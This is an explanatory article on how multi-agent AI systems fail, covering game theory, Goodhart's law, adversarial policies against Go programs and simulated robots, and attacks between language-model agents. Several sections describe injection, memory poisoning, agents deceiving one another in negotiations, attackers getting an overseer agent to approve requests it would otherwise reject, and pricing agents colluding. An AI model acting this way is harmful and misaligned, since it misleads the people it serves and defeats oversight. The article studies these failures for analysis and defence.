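# Modelling failures in multi-agent systems: victims and opponents, goals and metrics, and games

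## What counts as a failure when several agents interact?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. A program that sets prices for an online shop is an agent, and so is a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) once engineers connect it to tools that let it send messages, place orders or edit files. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, defines a multi-agent system as two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. The companies they consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, except in coding tools, where one agent hands out sub-tasks to others. But consumers' agents had begun to use companies'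 services as customers, so agents with different principals were starting to interact whether or not anyone had planned it.

Multi-agent systems can fail even when every agent works as its makers intended. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small demonstration with simulated cars. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on the American convention of yielding to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of yielding to the left. Another model described each traffic scene to both copies, and each copy chose what to do. Without the special training, a pair of models failed in 2 of 40 simulations. With it, the pair failed in 31 of 40 because the two cars did not clear a path. The demonstration shows that such failures are possible, but not how often real cars would block an ambulance,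 because the researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting conventions.

That is easy to call a failure because everyone involved wanted the ambulance to get through. Often, though, one party objects to an outcome that benefits another, and researchers disagree about what to call it.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma in numbers

The vocabulary for the harder cases comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) describes two bank robbers in separate cells who each get the same offer from a prosecutor. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Game theorists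 call staying silent "cooperating" (with the accomplice) and confessing "defecting".

A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, going by that player's own objective. Any four numbers in the right order will produce the dilemma. Here are 5, 3, 1 and 0, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
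| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A strategy is a player's complete plan for every situation that could arise. The prisoners move only once, and neither sees the other's move, so each has just two non-random strategies, cooperating and defecting. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row therefore does better by defecting in either case, and the same is true for Column. Both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

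That outcome is a Nash equilibrium: no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, write the condition as

$$u_i(a^*) \ge u_i(a'_i, a^*_{-i})$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative action $a'_i$. Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, $a^*$ is the full set of actions that everyone takes, and $a^*_{-i}$ is what everyone except $i$ does. Mutual defection passes the test, because a player who switches alone goes from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation does not, because a player who switches alone goes from 3 to 5.

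An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which no change can help one player without hurting another. Mutual defection is off the frontier, since both players prefer mutual cooperation. The other three outcomes are on it, even though the two in which only one player defects may be unfair. Any move away from 5, 0, for example, makes Row worse off.

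Welfare here is a total of how well the players do by their own objectives. If we add the payoffs, mutual cooperation gives 6, each outcome where only one player defects gives 5, and mutual defection gives 2. Mutual defection, the game's only equilibrium, therefore has the lowest total payoff.

Adding payoffs requires more assumptions than finding the equilibrium or the frontier, which only requires knowing how each player ranks the outcomes. To add payoffs, we also have to assume that a point for Row is worth the same as a point for Column. If we multiply all of Row's payoffs by 100, the equilibrium and the frontier don't change, but total welfare is now highest, at 500, when Row defects and Column cooperates. If one agent's payoff is in pounds and another's is in customer ratings, which outcome has the highest total depends on the exchange rate we choose.

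### Three ways to write an interaction down

A game like this is the most laborious of three kinds of description. The other two use an agent's goal (G), which is what people really want from its behaviour, and its metric (M), which is the measurable stand-in that it optimises. For example, a shop owner may want customers who keep coming back for years, while the pricing program maximises this week's revenue.

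Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, uses victim-and-opponent models and goal-and-metric models, which are both shorter to specify than games. In a victim-and-opponent model, one agent exploits weaknesses in another's picture of the world. In a goal-and-metric model, which may have no attacker, each agent has a goal and a metric, and the modeller asks when optimising the metrics damages the goals. Manheim remarks that game notation could express the same failures, but only with more complex specifications of the system and the interactions. A game specification has to list the players, what each can do, what each knows and when, and each player's payoff from every outcome. A game between two shops with ten possible prices each, for example, needs 100 pairs of payoffs, and it must also specify which shop sees the other's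 price first.

### Two definitions of failure

People don't agree on what counts as a multi-agent failure, and until they do, the choice of how to describe one matters less than it might seem. Manheim uses the term "multi-agent optimization failure" for cases where the actions of one or more other agents lead an agent that can do well in some circumstances to behave in a way that harms its own outcome. The agent's objective may no longer match its goal, or the link it had learned between its actions, the metric and the goal may no longer hold. This can happen with or without malice, and even while the system as a whole keeps working.

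The definition leaves open what an outcome must be worse than to count as a failure. When both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got if both had cooperated, partly because Column defected. But given Column's choice, Row did itself no harm by defecting, since cooperating would have brought it 0. The outcome is therefore a failure if we compare Row's payoff with what the two could have had together, but not if we compare it with what Row could have had by acting differently alone. Manheim probably intends the joint comparison at least some of the time, since the paper's categories include agents that clash despite having potentially compatible goals.

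Hammond and colleagues instead begin by asking whether people want the agents to cooperate, as in a team, or to compete, as in a market. Then they ask whether the agents' objectives are identical, partly different or completely opposed. They use the answers to distinguish three kinds of failure.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to achieve it together, as with the two cars and the ambulance. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win do not have the same objective in this sense, because each wants a different winner. When objectives are identical, the best outcome is easy to define, so miscoordination can be measured by how far the agents fall short of it.

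Conflict is any outcome off the Pareto frontier when agents' objectives partly differ. This definition is much broader than the everyday one. It covers wars and lawsuits, but also mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma and fishing fleets that empty a lake without any ill will. A small example is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If everybody's assistant does this, nobody can get a table.

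Hammond and colleagues admit that collusion has no universal definition. It usually means secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others, as in the textbook case of firms that agree to keep prices high for consumers. For AI systems, Hammond and colleagues use the word for unwanted cooperation in general, for three reasons. It can be hard to say that a trading algorithm intended anything, and the law may not yet cover what it did. And when the agents' communication looks nothing like ours, it can be hard to tell colluders who talk from colluders who only watch each other's moves.

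The sixth combination, in which people want cooperation but the objectives are completely opposed, is excluded because cooperation can't benefit both sides when every gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination to decrease as agents get better at communicating and modelling each other. But they think conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because in those cases the agents' own objectives are at odds with the outcome people want.

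We can now apply both definitions to the same little table of payoffs:

| Outcome | Manheim | Hammond and colleagues, cooperation wanted | Hammond and colleagues, competition wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (3, 3) | No failure | No failure | Collusion |
| Only one cooperates (0, 5) | Failure, if the cooperator misjudged the other | Not conflict: on the frontier | Not collusion |
| Both defect (1, 1) | Depends on the comparison | Conflict | The intended result |

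The middle row shows a disagreement that is easy to miss. Suppose Row has learned that cooperating earns 3 points, because it always has with earlier partners, and then meets a Column that defects. Row gets 0, one point less than if it had defected. This is the sort of failure Manheim has in mind. But 0, 5 is on the Pareto frontier, so it isn't conflict, and nobody would call it collusion. Hammond and colleagues discuss agents that are harmed by their own incompetence or vulnerability, but they treat these weaknesses as risk factors rather than as one of the three failure modes. Their treatment of extortion is a little awkward for the same reason. They list it as an instance of conflict, but a successful threat that nobody has to carry out can simply move money from one party to another and leave the outcome on the frontier.

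The most important disagreement between the two definitions is in the top row. If Row and Column are two sellers, cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting the other. When both keep the price high, each earns 3 instead of the 1 it would earn under competition. Nothing has failed under Manheim's definition, because neither seller has harmed its own outcome, but under the other definition this is a textbook case of collusion.

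Manheim acknowledges that the paper's list of failures leaves out cases where agents coordinate to manipulate the system. The paper discusses collusion only in some closing remarks, which point out that the listed failures can stop collusion from being beneficial. On this view, the problem with a price cartel is that it might fail to benefit its members. Hammond and colleagues, who call Manheim's paper the closest to their own, say that its focus on agents over-optimising imperfect models helps with some multi-agent risks but does not neatly capture all of them.

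### Whose loss?

You can't tell from a game's payoffs alone whether cooperation is desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a second story with the same structure as the first. Bill owns a blue cap and Rose owns a red one, but each likes the other's colour better. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, then getting the other cap for nothing is worth 4, swapping 3, both keeping 1, and giving a cap away for nothing 0, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Bill and Rose cooperate by trading, which hardly anyone would want to prevent. In the first story, cooperation means that two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, keep each other out of prison. The prosecutor set up that game to make cooperation fail, and does best from the outcome that is worst for the pair.

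The same goes for the two sellers once we count their buyers. Suppose the buyers get 8 when both prices are low and 2 when both are high (the numbers are invented, but any large enough difference will do). Raising prices together then increases the sellers' total welfare from 2 to 6 but lowers the total for sellers and buyers from 10 to 8. The low-price outcome also returns to the Pareto frontier, because no other outcome in the table improves on it without making the buyers or one of the sellers worse off. The sellers' choices and payoffs are the same as before, so these results change only because we now count the buyers.

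Pierucci and colleagues adopt Hammond and colleagues' three categories of miscoordination, conflict and collusion, but count only miscoordination as a "proper failure", because the agents don't reach their objectives. Conflict and collusion, they argue, follow directly from agents maximising their own payoffs. This distinction is useful for choosing remedies, since shared communication standards might fix miscoordination, while the other two call for changing the agents' incentives. It is less convincing as a definition, because it groups conflict with collusion even though conflict can leave the agents themselves worse off. Colluding sellers get what they want, whereas players who both defect get 1 each when they could have had 3 by both cooperating.

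Reid and colleagues define algorithmic collusion by whether agents break a rule, rather than by whether they cause a loss. Collusion is coordinated behaviour between agents with different principals that is prohibited by the shared framework, the rules that organisations accept when they put agents into a common marketplace or platform. A broken rule is easier to check for than a loss to consumers, but the definition depends on how well the rules are written. It would miss a price cartel that nobody thought to ban, and it would include a harmless arrangement that the rules happen to prohibit.

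Engineers who build teams of language-model agents mean something different by failure. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of this work, describes one classification with three groups: faults in specification and system design, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the work or deciding when to stop. Failure here means that the team did not do the job its principal gave it. By this standard, two pricing agents that quietly settled on a high price would look successful to their owners.

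Even the agents' owners can lose when the agents do well by their metric. Suppose the two pricing programs are meant to maximise revenue, and they raise it by keeping prices high together. If a competition authority then fines each owner more than the scheme brought in, the owners are worse off than if they had never used the programs. A payoff table that records only revenue will not include this loss.

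Anyone who models a multi-agent failure has to say whose loss counts, whether an agent's, the group's, the principals' or an outsider's. The outsider is the easiest to leave out. For example, a buyer who just pays the posted price makes no move in the sellers' game and so has no row or column in the payoff table. The modeller has to add the buyer's payoff deliberately.

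## What does a victim-and-opponent model explain?

To describe one agent's attack on another with a victim-and-opponent model, we need the victim's goal and metric, the opponent's goal, what the opponent knows about the victim, and what the opponent can change. The victim always chooses whatever scores best on its metric, so we don't need a game's full table of payoffs.

Manheim gives an example from electricity markets. Some grids set prices and producers' output with an optimisation program whose criteria are known. Without interfering with the program, an owner of power stations can use these criteria to work out how it would react to different maintenance schedules, and then time repairs so that prices move in the owner's favour. Enron, an American energy company, did this legally.

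Manheim has eight adversarial models, numbered 3.1 to 5.3. Further down the list, the opponent gets closer to the victim's own machinery:

| Model | What the opponent does |
|---|---|
| 3.1 Goal poisoning | Steers the victim towards cases that its metric measures badly |
| 3.2 Optimisation theft | Sorts the options beforehand so that the victim's own selection serves the opponent |
| 4.1 Input spoofing | Adds false data to what the victim learns from |
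| 4.2 Active input spoofing | Plants false sources where a victim that picks its own data will look |
| 4.3 Input filtering | Hides true data |
| 5.1 Reward modification | Rewrites the objective that the victim optimises |
| 5.2 Output interception | Changes the victim's answer after the victim has chosen it |
| 5.3 Data or label interception | Changes stored data, or the labels that tell the victim which answers are right |

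### Goal poisoning in numbers

In goal poisoning, the victim wants a high value of $x$ but sees only $X$, which is $x$ plus a random error. A condition $y$ determines how large the error tends to be. The opponent wants $x$ to be low:

$$G_V = x, \qquad M_V = X \sim \mathcal{N}(x, \sigma^2(y)), \qquad G_O = -x$$

In Manheim's version, the opponent sees both $X$ and $y$ and can pick out the cases where the error is large. Even a weaker opponent does a lot of damage. Suppose the victim chooses the option with the highest measured value from ten options, whose true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The opponent can't see or alter the true values. It can only set the standard deviation of the measurement error, $\sigma$, which is the same for all ten options.

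The highest of ten draws from that distribution is 1.54 on average. Error spreads the readings out, to a variance of $1 + \sigma^2$, so the highest reading averages $1.54\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. But on average only a fraction $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ of a reading is true value, and the rest is error. Multiplying the two gives the expected true value of the victim's pick:

$$\frac{1.54}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

| Standard deviation of the error | Average reading of the pick | Average true value of the pick |
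|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 4.87 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 15.46 | 0.15 |

The metric improves as the goal gets worse. Someone who monitored only the metric would conclude that the victim was finding better and better options.

Equal noise on every option can't push the victim's average below zero, which is what it would get by picking at random. To push it lower, the opponent has to make some options noisier than others. Suppose it knows the true values, and makes the readings of the five worst options extremely noisy while leaving the five best exact. In 31 cases out of 32, at least one of the five errors is positive, and so large that the victim picks one of the worst options, which average −0.74. In the remaining case the victim gets the best option, worth 1.54 on average. Overall the pick is worth about −0.67, so the victim would do better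 to ignore its metric and pick at random.

Plain noise causes losses even without an opponent. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) discuss several ways a measure stops being a good guide once somebody optimises it. In the simplest, which they call regressional, choosing by an inexact measure also selects for its errors, and they argue that no choice of measure avoids this. So an opponent that adds noise makes an existing weakness worse, and we can't tell from a single bad pick whether the cause was sabotage or an inaccurate sensor.

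### Optimisation theft

Optimisation theft is less intuitive, because the opponent's preparations look useless until the victim acts. Manheim's formulas are

$$M_V = G_V + X, \qquad M_O = G_O \cdot X$$

where $X$ is something irrelevant that the victim's metric happens to reward. Suppose a purchasing agent scores suppliers by the quality of their goods plus the polish of their brochures, since it can't tell the two apart. A second agent draws up the shortlist, and secretly works for one group of suppliers. It keeps its clients if their brochures are polished and its clients' rivals if their brochures are plain. If half of each group has polished brochures, the shortlist contains as many rivals as clients and looks fair. The purchasing agent then favours polished brochures, and every one of those belongs to a client.

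In the formulas, $G_O$ is +1 for a client and −1 for a rival, and $X$ is +1 for a polished brochure and −1 for a plain one. The second agent keeps the suppliers for which $G_O X$ is +1. This helps its clients only once the purchasing agent selects for high $X$.

Manheim, following the earlier paper with Garrabrant, claims that if $X$ is normally distributed, the opponent's goal and metric have zero correlation over all states, and a positive correlation among the states that the victim selects. The claim about zero correlation needs another condition. If $X$ has mean $\mu$ and is independent of $G_O$, then

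$$\mathrm{Cov}(G_O,\, G_O X) = \mu\, E[G_O^2] - \mu\, E[G_O]^2 = \mu\,\mathrm{Var}(G_O)$$

If the opponent's goal varies, this is zero only when $\mu$ is zero. For example, if $X$ has a mean and standard deviation of 1 and $G_O$ is a standard normal variable, the correlation is 0.71 before the victim selects anything. Whether $\mu$ is zero matters in practice because the zero correlation hides the theft. An auditor who checked the shortlist would find no sign of favouritism if half the brochures were polished, but might well find one if most of them were.

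The other half of the claim is correct, because a victim that rewards $X$ ends up with states where $X$ is high. If $G_V$, $G_O$ and $X$ are independent standard normal variables and the victim accepts the top tenth of states by its metric, the average of $X$ among those states is 1.24, and the correlation between the opponent's goal and its metric rises from 0 to 0.85.

It is less clear that the victim loses anything. If the clients' goods are as good as their rivals', the purchasing agent buys the same quality as before, and there is no failure under Manheim's definition. With a continuous $X$, the opponent tends to keep extreme values, which makes the victim's metric noisier. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this makes the metric less useful to its owner. The harm then occurs through the same mechanism as in goal poisoning.

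### False data and direct control

In models 4.1 to 4.3, the opponent manipulates the victim's evidence. Manheim's examples include false reviews and traders who try to make other traders' programs detect false demand by posting orders they intend to cancel. If a trader uses real purchases to start a rush of buying, Manheim classifies this as adversarial optimisation instead, because the market has actually changed and the victim has misread the change.

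Filtering can do similar damage even when all the data is true. Suppose 60 of a shop's 100 customers are satisfied, and the shop discourages 30 of the other 40 from leaving a review. If everyone else leaves one, an agent that reads the reviews will find that 60 of 70 reviewers, or 86%, were satisfied. Checking each review for authenticity won't help, because they are all genuine.

Models 5.1 to 5.3, in which the opponent controls the system the victim runs on, fit the general description less well. In output interception, the victim may be right about everything except the security of its equipment and choose correctly, but the opponent then changes its answer before it is delivered. Better judgement would not have prevented this, so the remedy is ordinary computer security.

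Both groups have present-day counterparts among language-model agents. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) sort 193 threats into nine categories, including injection (slipping instructions into material that an agent reads) and memory poisoning (corrupting records that agents store and share). They drafted the threats with generative AI and had a specialist review them, so the number reflects how finely they divided the subject and does not measure how often attacks happen. Injection also blurs Manheim's distinction between spoofed inputs and direct control. A language model reads its instructions and its data as the same kind of text, so a false document can work as a command.

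### Why it helps the opponent if the victim stands still

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row has to consider what Column might do. If Row knows that Column always cooperates, Row can treat Column as a fixed part of the environment and only has to compare a payoff of 5 for defecting with 3 for cooperating.

The same simplification works for long interactions. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, start from a Markov game, in which play moves from state to state and each new state depends on what both agents do. They then hold the victim's policy fixed, a policy being the rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. With $s$ for the current state, $a_\alpha$ for the opponent's action and $a_\nu$ for the victim's, the opponent faces

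$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

Here $T$ gives the probability of each next state, and $\pi_\nu$ is the victim's policy. Once we substitute the victim's policy into $T$, the only choice left is the opponent's, so the two-player game becomes a Markov decision process. This is the standard single-agent problem in reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error. The opponent only needs to play against the victim often enough, without access to its internal workings.

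A fixed policy can still react to an opponent. A chess program, for example, answers every move but follows the same rule in every game. Gleave and colleagues defend assuming a fixed policy because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it so that later training can't introduce new faults. Freezing also lets an attacker practise against the same model for as long as they like.

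### Robots and Go programs

Gleave and colleagues tried this on simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which players practice against copies or older versions of themselves. In one game, a humanoid runner has to cross a line and a humanoid blocker has to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. An adversarial blocker with less than 3% of the runner's practice won 86% of the time. It lay contorted on the ground the whole time, and the runner fell over.

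To find out why, the researchers blinded the runner to its opponent's position. The blinded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, losing 78% of games, but beat the adversary in 99%. So the adversary had been winning by affecting what the runner saw. Strange behaviour alone doesn't explain those wins, because blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games. But in a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the adversaries for two of the three victims did worse than ordinary opponents.

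Retraining the runner against its adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the old one had, this time by tripping the runner.

These robots were not especially good at their games, but much stronger players can be fooled too. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against frozen copies of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The training used about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its weights. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human.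 When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

Yet human amateurs beat the adversary. The adversary wins against KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A victim's false belief is rarely recorded as a number like this. No single scale of playing strength can describe the results, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

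Two other superhuman programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. People had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

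KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against one retrained version, even though that version searched only 32 positions per move. After more practice against retrained versions, the adversary won 47% of 400 games with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was training on hand-made examples of the attack, for which they used later versions of KataGo that never lost to the original adversary. Further training raised the adversary's win rate back to 92%, using 8% as much computing power as the defence, and another adversary won 91% of games with a quite different attack. The second defence was to alternate attack and defence for nine rounds. The final defender still lost 90% of games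 to a variant of the ring attack trained with 26% as much computing power as the defender, and 81% to one trained with 5%. The third was to replace the type of neural network, but the ring attack worked on the new program too.

More search did help the defenders. When the final defender from the nine rounds searched 65,536 positions per move, the last adversary's win rate fell to 42%. That is still a poor result for a superhuman program against a strategy that amateurs can refute. With the network type ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would choose. They did not test this explanation directly.

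### One language model against another

An opponent of a language-model agent mostly acts by talking to it. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,049 games among fifteen such agents. One agent held $100 and was told to keep as much as possible, and the other asked for money for a cause, without threats or lies. The identity of the agent holding the money accounted for 47% of the variation in how much changed hands, while the identity of the agent asking accounted for only 2%. These figures became 22% and 4% after the researchers removed three holders that never lost and two agents they had trained to persuade.

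The holders that lost least were mostly those that refused the opening request. Training could create or destroy this habit. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant persuades somebody. The dialogues contained nothing malicious and almost no refusals. As a holder, the model went from giving away 12% of its money to giving away 84%. So a company that builds a sales assistant could accidentally make it an easy victim. Training another small model on refusals had the opposite effect, reducing its losses from 95% of its money to 1%.

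This result looks much better for defenders than the ones from Go, but the tests were easier. The researchers tested the improved holder against only two requesters, neither of which had practised against it. After its retraining, KataGo also did very well against old attacks, and only a new adversary exposed the remaining weakness. The small share that Sadab and colleagues attribute to the requester was also measured with general-purpose models that had not trained against a particular holder. Every holder had instructions to keep the money, so some of the differences between holders may come from how strictly they follow instructions.

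Lying seems to work better than honest argument. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a meeting time for their users. The first agent got its preferred slot in 2.7% of runs when instructed to negotiate fairly, 36.3% when instructed to persuade, and 69.7% when instructed to deceive. In other experiments, the second agent acted as an overseer that approved or rejected requests, and every attacking model got approvals for requests that the overseer would otherwise have rejected. The researchers told the agents to do these things, so the results show what the models can do when asked, not how often they would try it unprompted.

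It is unclear whether more capable models will be more or less vulnerable as victims. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Including this reasoning in the message to the other agent raised the success rate of persuasion by 21 percentage points on average. But reasoning also made the models up to 10 points less likely to accept wrong answers on factual questions. Because reasoning improved both attack and defence, these results don't show which side would gain if both became more capable.

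The damage can also appear after the opponent has gone. In *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), an agent accepted a claim on one subject, such as who should be responsible for online privacy, and then worked on an unrelated task. The earlier persuasion could change how the agent did the later task even though the finished work looked normal, so a test that compares only finished work would not detect the change.

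### Where the description stops working

The victim in these models never revises its policy. That is realistic for one frozen release, but KataGo's developers responded to attacks, and so did the defenders in the nine rounds of Tseng and colleagues. Given enough search, each new defender usually beat the adversary it had trained against, and then a newer adversary beat the defender. We can write each step as a new victim-and-opponent model, but we can't use these models to work out whether the sequence ever settles down, or what a victim should do if it expects an attack, such as noisier readings in goal poisoning. To answer those questions, we have to treat the victim as a player too.

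Goal poisoning also assumes that the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, with $G_O = -x$. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games because, they point out, even the best possible policy may be exploitable in collaborative settings such as driving. A driver who always brakes to avoid a crash will let pushy drivers in, but braking is still better than crashing. Being taken advantage of on the road may therefore not reveal a flaw, whereas losing reliably to a weak player in a contest like Go does.

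In the scheduling experiments of Smith and colleagues, attackers who used persuasion got their preferred slot far more often, but 34.9% of their negotiations ended with no meeting, usually because the target offered a compromise and the attacker turned it down. If the preferred slot counts as 1, an acceptable slot as 0.5, and a costly slot or no deal as 0, the attackers gained almost nothing on average from persuasion. Labelling the two agents opponent and victim makes a breakdown look like a successful defence, even though it leaves both users without a meeting.

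Some failures also have no opponent. Manheim acknowledges that the examples mostly involve two parties and leave out indirect manipulation through other agents. A group in which only some members are hostile doesn't fit the two roles either. The mismatched cars that blocked an ambulance fit them even less. Neither car gained from the other's mistake, so calling one the victim and the other the opponent would be arbitrary.

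## What does giving each agent a goal and a metric explain?

A failure can start with a single agent and no attacker, because the agent's metric can diverge from its goal in several ways.

### One agent and one metric

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general problem that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimisation that collapses the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish four forms.

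The regressional form is the one behind the noisy readings in goal poisoning, where the highest reading tends to include a large error.

In the extremal form, optimisation leads to extreme cases where the old relationship no longer holds. One possible cause is that the model was always too simple. Suppose a field yields $10x - x^2$ with $x$ units of fertiliser. A farmer who has only used between 0 and 1 units could take the yield to be $10x$ and never be wrong by more than 1. But with 10 units, the farmer would expect a yield of 100 and get nothing. In other cases the relationship itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was built for.

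The causal form requires an intervention. A school that admits the pupils with the highest grades is only selecting, and grades may be a decent guide to learning. If a teacher changes the grades, they no longer measure learning, even if they were accurate before. A well-meant and well-informed intervention can have the same effect. Someone who builds many windmills where the wind is strongest may slow the wind so much that the measurements used to choose the site are no longer accurate.

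In the adversarial form, an agent with different goals causes the collapse. This includes optimisation theft and cases where the optimiser itself offers the incentive. For example, the British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

Manheim's later paper uses a slightly different list of four forms for single agents. It splits the extremal form in two and leaves out the adversarial form, which needs a second agent. The multi-agent failures in the paper are mostly new ways to trigger these four.

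### When more optimisation does harm

The four forms don't tell us how much damage to expect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, approach this by writing the metric as the goal plus a discrepancy:

$$M = G + \xi$$

They keep only the options with the highest metric, say the top 1%, and ask how M and G correlate among those. As the selection gets stricter, the correlation may approach zero, so optimising further is useless. They call this the weak Goodhart's law. In the strong version, the correlation becomes negative, so optimising further does harm.

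Which version applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly large discrepancies become rare. With a normal distribution, they become rare very quickly. If the goal and the discrepancy are both normal and independent, the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly, and the goal keeps rising.

Very large discrepancies are much more common with a power law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy follows a power law, the correlation becomes negative. In their calculations, the goal first rises, then falls back to the average we would get without selecting.

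It isn't obvious why a good option should score worse than a bad one. The reason is that when a power-law error exceeds some large value, it tends to exceed it by a lot. If the probability density of an error of size $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\beta}$, then among options that pass a high threshold $m$, those with goal $g$ have an average metric of

$$m + \frac{m-g}{\beta-2}$$

With $\beta = 4$ and a threshold of 10, an option with a goal of 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass, and those that pass average 14.5 on the metric. An option with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 10, so fewer pass, but those that do average 15. Among options that pass, a higher metric therefore suggests a worse option.

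Optimizing a metric can be harmful even if its initial correlation with the goal is high. With a correlation of 0.99, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough estimate for power-law discrepancies is that keeping fewer than about 14% of the options can be counterproductive. For normal distributions, their formula puts the point where the correlation fades at about one option in 50 billion. The 14% threshold also depends on how the goal is distributed. When the goal also followed a power law, with a thinner tail than the discrepancy, the harm in one of their calculations began only at about one option in four million. If the goal has the thicker tail, the metric remains an excellent guide.

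They also simulated a recommendation program that changes its user's tastes. The metric underestimated how much the recommendations would change those tastes, but its correlation with the goal was 0.8. Out of 100,000 candidate programs, the one with the highest metric scored 986 on the goal, while the best program scored 56,539. The simulation is a toy, but it shows how feedback between a program and its surroundings can cause very large discrepancies between the metric and the goal.

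Most of these proofs assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, which is often unrealistic. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. Let $v_G$ and $v_\xi$ be the variances of the goal and the discrepancy, and $c$ their covariance. If both are normal and $v_G > v_\xi$, then at high thresholds the expected goal is approximately

$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{v_G + c}{v_G + v_\xi + 2c}\, m$$

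This keeps rising with $m$, so dependence doesn't make optimisation harmful in the normal case. The condition on the variances is needed, because with $v_G = 1$, $v_\xi = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, the fraction is −0.25 and the goal falls as the metric rises. But that metric is negatively correlated with the goal before any optimisation, so the optimiser has not ruined a good measure.

Their heavy-tailed example is much worse. The goal averages 1 and can't go below 0, and large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is low. Selecting for a high metric then drives the expected goal towards 0. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the tail is lighter. If the smallest possible discrepancy is 1, the expected goal at a threshold of 10 is about 0.01 for one heavy tail and about 0.0001 for a lighter one. This single constructed example is enough to show that we can't judge a metric by the tail of its discrepancy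 alone.

The two papers use "strong" and "weak" differently:

| Goal and discrepancy | What happens to the goal | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | Keeps rising | Very weak | Benign |
| Bounded goal, exponential discrepancy | Levels off below its maximum | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded goal, power-law discrepancy | Rises, then falls back to the unselected average | Strong | Weak |
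| Discrepancy with its thickest tail where the goal is worst | Falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

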